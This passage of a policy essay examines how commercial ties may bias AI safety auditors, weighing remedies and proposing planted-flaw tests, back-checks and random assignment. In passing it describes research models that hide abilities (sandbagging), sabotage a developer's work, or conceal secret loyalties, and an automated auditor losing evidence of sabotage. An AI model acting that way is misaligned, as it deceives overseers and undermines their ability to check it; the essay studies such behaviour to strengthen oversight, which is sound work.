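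- There is a 10% chance that the developer would end the partnership and the firm would lose half of its deployment profit, which costs another $4 million a year on average.

| Remedy | Yearly profit still at risk from an honest adverse report |
|---|---|
| No remedy | $8.4m |
| 70% cap on services sold to the developer | $8.4m |
| Separate unit for auditors | $8.4m for the firm, possibly much less for the auditors themselves |
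| Disclosure | $8.4m, but readers know about it |
| Pooled funding, with the developer still choosing its auditor | $8.4m |
| Pooled funding and outside assignment | $8.0m |
| Ban on partnerships with the developer | $4.4m |
| Ban on all deployment of the developer's model | $0.4m |
| The same ban as a two-year cooling-off period | $0.4m, plus any deployment work the firm hopes for later |

The cap has no effect because the firm sells the developer nothing except the audit. Separate units, like those Britain's regulator required, help only to the extent that the auditors' pay and promotion no longer depend on the rest of the firm. A ban on partnerships removes the developer's most direct way to punish the firm, but the firm's other customers can still react to the report.

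Cooling-off rules usually apply to people who change jobs, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 suggests a similar two-year wait between consultancy by a related company and certification. For an AI auditor, a waiting period after the audit matters more than one before it. If a firm could sign a partnership the day after its report, it would conduct the audit while hoping for the sales described in earlier sections. A two-year wait would delay those sales and make them less certain. The evaluator's knowledge of customers would also go out of date more slowly than under a permanent ban, since the firm could return to deployment work between audits.

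Pooled funding is the most popular proposal, but it has almost no effect in this example. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common pool. She compared the current system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* uses Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began by inspecting steam boilers, as a model for creating trusted institutions before the first disaster.

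The proposal suits evaluators whose main income is the fee. If five developers each paid $5 million into a fund split equally among five evaluators, and one developer left after a harsh report, each evaluator would lose $1 million. Under direct payment, the evaluator that wrote the report would lose all $5 million. A compulsory levy would prevent even the $1 million loss. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, so it could probably collect money for auditors the same way, but under the act developers pay their auditors directly.

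A fund doesn't stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor, which is why the Gujarat experiment combined central payment with random assignment. In AI, assigned auditors would also need guaranteed access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's legislature, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Evaluators can still worry about losing access even when their income is secure. The Illinois act gives the auditor a right to all materials it reasonably needs, which helps during the audit, but the developer can hire a different auditor the following year.

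None of the payment reforms affects self-review, in which a firm audits its own work. If the firm had helped build the developer's safeguards, the only remedies would be a ban, a long enough gap between building and auditing, or a different auditor for that part of the system. A ban only on auditing one's own work would exclude less expertise than a ban on every commercial tie, because the firm could still audit the parts it had not built.

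## How the missing evidence could be collected

No published study seems to compare AI safety audits by evaluators that do other business with the developer to audits by evaluators that don't. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that research is still needed on when and how evaluators are swayed.

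Existing audit reports can't supply this evidence. OpenAI's four embedded assessors each study a different subject, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, so their reports would differ even if none of them had commercial ties to OpenAI. Anthropic's evaluators are closer to a fair comparison because they include Accenture, a business partner, and METR, which takes no fee. But the two have different access to Anthropic, and comparing only two organisations couldn't separate the effect of a commercial tie from their other differences.

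### What researchers would need to know about each audit

A useful comparison would need at least these facts about each audit:

- what the evaluator earned from the audit, and who paid
- what else it sold to the developer or was negotiating to sell
- what it earned from reselling the developer's products, what it bought from the developer, and any shares it held
- what it found, as written before the developer's review
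- what the developer removed from the report, and why
- what later went wrong with the audited model

The last item is useful only if researchers know which version of the model the evaluator examined. Kalkar and colleagues propose that every verification record state the version, its components, its permitted uses and whatever the evaluator left out. Without this information, if a model fails in March, they can't tell whether it is the same version the evaluator tested in January.

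Three public sources will supply some of the missing evidence. The first is the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits from January 2028. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The second is California's registry, which AI auditors must join by 2029. It will help researchers list auditors to study, but that list won't show what each one earned or found at a particular developer. The third is the AEF-1 checklist that some evaluators publish with their reports.

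| Data | Illinois audit and incident reports | California's registry | AEF-1 checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps who paid, but probably not how much |
| Other income, resale, purchases and shares | Conflicts of interest, probably without amounts | Unclear | Potential conflicts, probably without amounts |
| Findings | Yes, after redaction | Probably not | In the report that the checklist accompanies |
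| Redactions | The reasons, but not the missing text | Probably not | Unclear |
| Later incidents | Yes, though perhaps only to state officials | Probably not | No |

The checklists are risky to use as data, because their question about employment misses job talks and recent jobs, as Bak-Coleman pointed out.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the amounts of money involved, which companies will want to keep secret. A regulator or university could collect exact figures in confidence and publish only results for groups of audits. Even broad bands would help, such as whether the developer's products bring in less than 1% or more than 20% of the evaluation unit's income.

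### Tests with planted flaws

In a planted-flaw test, the organisers know what is wrong with a model because they put it there. A test of commercial ties could work like this:

1. An organiser with no stake in the result makes several copies of a developer's model. It trains a flaw into some and leaves the others sound, then checks that only the flawed copies misbehave in the intended way.
2. The organiser records the flaws in a sealed answer key.
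3. Tied and untied evaluators examine the copies with the same access and time, without knowing how many are flawed.
4. Each evaluator gives the organiser a confidential list of what it found, then writes the report it would publish.
5. The organiser opens the key and counts the flaws found, the flaws reported and the false alarms.

AI researchers have run similar exercises to test auditing methods rather than auditors' independence. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* credits a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues with proposing "auditing games", in which one team gives a model a known problem and others try to uncover it.

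Researchers now have many more models to work with, because *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 altered versions of an openly available model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and most have learned not to admit it. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when limited to ordinary chat, and in 58% when given a tool that tries many varied prompts. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as success, so the figures don't measure how often it would have raised a false alarm.

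Two exercises that included sound models had very different results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could spot models that hid their abilities. The team had five models, two of them flawed, and judged only one of the five correctly after up to 160 person-hours. It missed a flawed model and accused all three sound ones, which had harmless oddities meant to mislead it. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right. An Anthropic researcher judged all five models in another test correctly within two hours, according to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Three of those models sabotaged Anthropic's work, but nobody had trained them to hide it.

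A test of commercial ties should be easier than the first of these and harder than the second. If every evaluator finds all the flaws, or every evaluator finds none, the results can't show whether ties make a difference. Organisers could set the difficulty with AI investigators, which can repeat a test as often as needed, whereas a human can't repeat it after seeing the answer. But the main test still needs human evaluators, because AI investigators have no customers to lose.

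The choice of flaws can also favour one group. In the AuditBench tests, ordinary chat exposed a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts and excessive deference to users in only 17. A tool that runs long test conversations exposed the first in 37 attempts and the second in 41. If tied evaluators happened to use different tools from untied ones, a narrow set of flaws could make one group look more lenient than it was. The severity of the flaws matters too. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports that the AI auditor caught a flaw that changed predictions by a lot for only 1% of patients in all three runs, but never caught one that changed predictions slightly for 18% of patients.

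Keeping the answers secret is difficult. In the pilot described in *CrossAudit* (2026), the researchers registered a digital fingerprint of their answer key in advance, then exposed the key through a mistake in their file settings. Anyone could also have worked out the key from the public program that generated the defects. The key can also be wrong. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) had to correct an older key that listed only one of two defects, which meant auditors lost marks for a valid finding. A referee should therefore check any unexpected finding before calling it a false alarm.

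#### Finding a flaw and reporting it

The confidential list in step 4 makes it possible to separate DeAngelo's two factors. In an invented example, 100 flaws go to each kind of evaluator:

| Stage | Tied evaluators | Untied evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw shows up in the evaluator's test records | 88 | 84 |
| The evaluator names it in the confidential list | 80 | 78 |
| The evaluator tells the developer | 79 | 77 |
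| The evaluator includes it in its draft public report | 60 | 75 |

The tied evaluators in the example know the model better and find slightly more, but they leave out 19 flaws they had told the developer about. A researcher who saw only the published reports might have blamed poor testing. The last row has to use the draft because the developer could remove findings from both kinds of report. A large gap between the first two rows would be harder to interpret, since an evaluator could overlook a flaw in its own records through carelessness or unconscious bias.

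Evidence can also be lost before the final report without any commercial pressure. Treutlein and colleagues used an automated auditor that correctly flagged sabotage in almost all the relevant summaries of individual conversations. But its overall report mentioned the sabotage for only one of the three flawed models, because the evidence got lost among thousands of other conversations. The test therefore needs untied evaluators for comparison, since their omissions show how much evidence is lost without commercial pressure.

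#### Evaluators who know it is a test

An announced test would measure how well evaluators find flaws, but it could easily miss the leniency that commercial ties are supposed to cause. An evaluator that knows it is being tested has a strong reason to be thorough and candid. It can also report an artificial flaw without losing business, since no customer will cancel a project over a model that nobody sells.

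A better version would hide the flaws in real audits. Evaluators would agree at the start of the year that some models they receive might contain planted flaws, but wouldn't be told which ones. The organiser would reveal a flaw only after the evaluator had submitted its draft report, so the evaluator would write the draft believing its customers might read about a real defect. The developer would have to cooperate and keep the test secret from its sales staff. Treutlein and colleagues' flawed models were altered versions of Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer can make such copies.

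Some evaluators would probably behave better all year because any audit might be a test. This would improve audits but make the results harder to interpret. If evaluators that sell other services to the firms they audit still reported fewer problems than evaluators that don't, that would be strong evidence of harm. If they reported just as many, it might only be because they knew they could be tested.

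Planted flaws differ from natural ones, and most published exercises that use them test only a model's behaviour. The Illinois auditors will mainly check whether a developer followed its safety plan. Testing how well they do this would require planting gaps in the developer's records, which is riskier because real employees rely on those records.

### The number of audits needed

Suppose untied evaluators report 80% of serious flaws and tied ones report 60%, and each audit contains one flaw. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false positive. The number of audits needed in each group is then

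[1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 82

In the formula, 0.7 is the average of the two reporting rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection.

This assumes that every audit gives independent information. But if a skilled evaluator does four audits, it will probably do well in all of them, so the fourth tells researchers less than the first did. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation. If the correlation is 0.2, the required number of audits rises by a factor of

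1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

which gives about 131 audits, or 33 evaluators, in each group. That makes 66 evaluators in all, in a field of a few dozen organisations. Anthropic calls recruiting enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results "near-impossible".

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many defects an auditor catches. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which audits caught 10 of 12 planted defects. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 55% to 95%, so the test could not distinguish an auditor that catches 60% of defects from one that catches 80%.

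Giving each evaluator more flaws reduces the number of evaluators needed, but only up to a point.

| Flaws per evaluator | Multiplier at a correlation of 0.2 | Evaluators needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 82 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 33 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 23 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 18 |

Each group would need 17 evaluators even with an unlimited number of flaws, because adding flaws doesn't reduce the chance of recruiting unusually good or bad evaluators. Several flaws in one model may also interfere with each other. When the two AI auditors in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* faced two defects at once, they reported exactly one in 62% to 100% of tasks. If people also tend to stop after their first discovery, organisers should spread the flaws across separate copies of the model.

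Researchers can do better by comparing each evaluator with itself, because its general skill then cancels out. On the same assumptions, they would need about 66 flaws under each condition. Six evaluators could each judge 11 flaws at a developer they have a tie with and 11 at a developer they have no tie with. This assumes that ties affect all six about equally. If the effect varied widely, researchers would need more evaluators to draw conclusions about the field as a whole.

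One developer's flaws might be harder to find than the other's, so evaluators with no ties to either developer should examine both sets too. Suppose that a consultancy reports 60% of the flaws at its partner and 80% at the partner's rival, while the evaluators without ties report 75% and 80%. Their five-point gap would suggest that the partner's flaws were harder to find, and the consultancy's tie could account for the other 15 points of its 20-point gap. This comparison would not work with a consultancy that is a partner of both developers, as Accenture is of Anthropic and OpenAI.

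### Back-checks by an untied evaluator

Planted flaws show whether evaluators catch problems somebody thought of in advance. Back-checks, which the Gujarat experiment also used, can cover real problems. The developer would first save the exact model, settings and documents that the first evaluator used. An outside body would then draw a random sample of the first evaluator's conclusions and ask an untied evaluator to repeat the work behind them without seeing those conclusions. A referee would settle any disagreement and check the first evaluator's records to see whether it had missed the problem or had found it but not reported it.

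The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a similar practice called replication testing, in which outsiders rerun a developer's own evaluations. It says assessors usually repeat results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That is a sensible way to find dangerous errors, but it works poorly for detecting leniency because a lenient auditor's conclusions are likely to look unremarkable. The sample should therefore include many reassuring conclusions.

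Audits by evaluators without commercial ties to the firm also need back-checks, to provide a comparison. In an invented example, back-checkers overturn 30% of the favourable conclusions from evaluators with ties and 22% of those from evaluators without ties. Commercial ties might then explain only the difference of eight percentage points. Even that difference could have another cause, because evaluators with ties are also likely to be larger and to have different staff.

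Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the referee should rerun a disputed test several times. The Frontier Model Forum says that replication takes a lot of time and computing power, that assessors often can't get a near-identical version of the model, and that some of the necessary equipment may be too sensitive to share. The second evaluator may also worry about losing future access, in which case both evaluators could be too lenient and still agree.

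*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a cheaper kind of review, in which an evaluator's staff who don't work inside the developer periodically check the findings of those who do. This might catch embedded staff who have become too friendly with the developer's employees. It wouldn't help much with commercial ties, because the reviewers work for the same firm, which has the same sales to lose.

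### Random assignment of evaluators

Developers may choose tied evaluators for their easiest or hardest audits. Assigning evaluators by lottery would prevent this. An outside body would approve a pool of competent evaluators, some tied and some not, then draw one for each audit. All of them would get the same time, access and publication terms, and planted flaws or back-checks would show how accurate their reports were. The Gujarat experiment randomly assigned pollution auditors and back-checked their reports, but it also introduced new payment rules at the same time.

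A lottery would make the audits comparable, but the evaluators could still differ. If tied evaluators reported fewer flaws, the cause might be their business with the developer, or consultancies might be worse at this work than specialist non-profits. To isolate the effect of the tie, researchers would have to randomise it. They could, for example, draw lots to decide which consultancies must promise not to sell anything related to the developer's models for two years after an audit. If those consultancies reported more flaws than the others, the likely reason would be that the others hoped for later sales. Consultancies with large existing practices would probably refuse to take part, so the result would apply mostly to firms with less business to lose.

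The small number of developers is a worse problem for the lottery than for a planted-flaw test, where organisers can make as many copies as they want. If five developers each had one audit a year, the simplest comparison, with 82 audits in each of two groups, would take about 33 years. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require audits every six months and cut this to about 16 years. To finish sooner, researchers would have to treat the separate parts of each audit as the units of study, or combine the lottery with planted flaws.

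Connecticut may be a good place to try a lottery on a small scale. Kalkar and colleagues report that a law passed in May 2026 lets the state choose up to five organisations to check AI systems against standards it sets. Five are too few for a precise answer, but the state could find out whether developers would accept an evaluator they hadn't chosen.

### Before and after new rules

Researchers could use new laws as natural experiments, because the laws will change what some evaluators may sell. If the attorney general of Illinois decided that the state's audit law forbids commercial partnerships between a developer and its auditor, some evaluators would have to give up a partnership. Researchers could then compare how their audits changed with how audits changed at evaluators that had no such partnership.

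In an invented example, a rule requires some evaluators to end partnerships, and the number of serious problems they report per audit rises from two to five. Among evaluators that never had partnerships, the number rises from three to five. The first increase is larger by one, so the rule may have led evaluators to report about one more serious problem per audit. This estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers can partly check by comparing how the groups changed in earlier years.

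Few evaluators have published enough audits to establish a baseline for their earlier years. Several things will also change at around the same time. In Illinois, evaluators will gain a legal right to see the materials they need in the same month that audits become compulsory. California will start approving verification organisations by 2028, and models will keep improving. Unless a rule forces a particular group of evaluators to give up business, researchers will only be able to compare audits before and after 2028, and that comparison couldn't show the effect of commercial ties.

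The state will collect data on later incidents, but these may be a poor measure of whether audits succeed. Critical incidents should be rare, and a careful audit may lead a developer to notice and report more of them, so the number reported could rise because audits had improved.

This design costs the least, but somebody has to start collecting data before the rules take effect. Evaluators could save their 2027 fee records, contracts and draft findings now and give them to a university that promises to keep them confidential.

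### Who would pay, and what could start first

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the simplest kind of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, 164 ordinary audits would cost about $49 million to $98 million. A planted-flaw test with six evaluators would be far cheaper. Each evaluator might spend 240 person-hours at each of two developers, the same amount of time Taylor and colleagues' team had for its final game. At an invented rate of $200 an hour, the evaluators' time would cost about $576,000. Making the flawed models would cost extra, and examining 22 flaws per evaluator might take more time than this.

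Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for research on the quality of audits. The first three may own part of an AI developer, and insurers might prefer results that help them justify higher premiums. They could all pay into a fund run by a body that publishes its research plan in advance and its results whatever they are. A government institute such as Britain's AI Security Institute would be a natural organiser, since it has already run an auditing game and doesn't sell consulting.

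Secrecy would delay some designs more than others. Organisers can practise on openly released models without any developer's permission, but a test of commercial ties needs models from a company that the evaluators do business with. Back-checks also require a developer to give a second organisation access to its secrets, and random assignment requires it to give up its choice of evaluator. The ranking below is by how soon each design could start, not by how convincing its results would be.

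| Order | Design | What could happen in 2027 | What has to come later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted-flaw tests | Practice tests on released models; a first test of ties if one or two developers cooperate | Surprise tests inside real audits |
| 2 | Back-checks | A pilot at a developer that already uses both tied and untied evaluators | Routine random checks at several developers |
| 3 | Before-and-after comparison | Collecting contracts and draft findings | Results, from 2029 at the earliest |
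| 4 | Random assignment | A small state pilot | A law or an agreement among developers to accept assigned evaluators |
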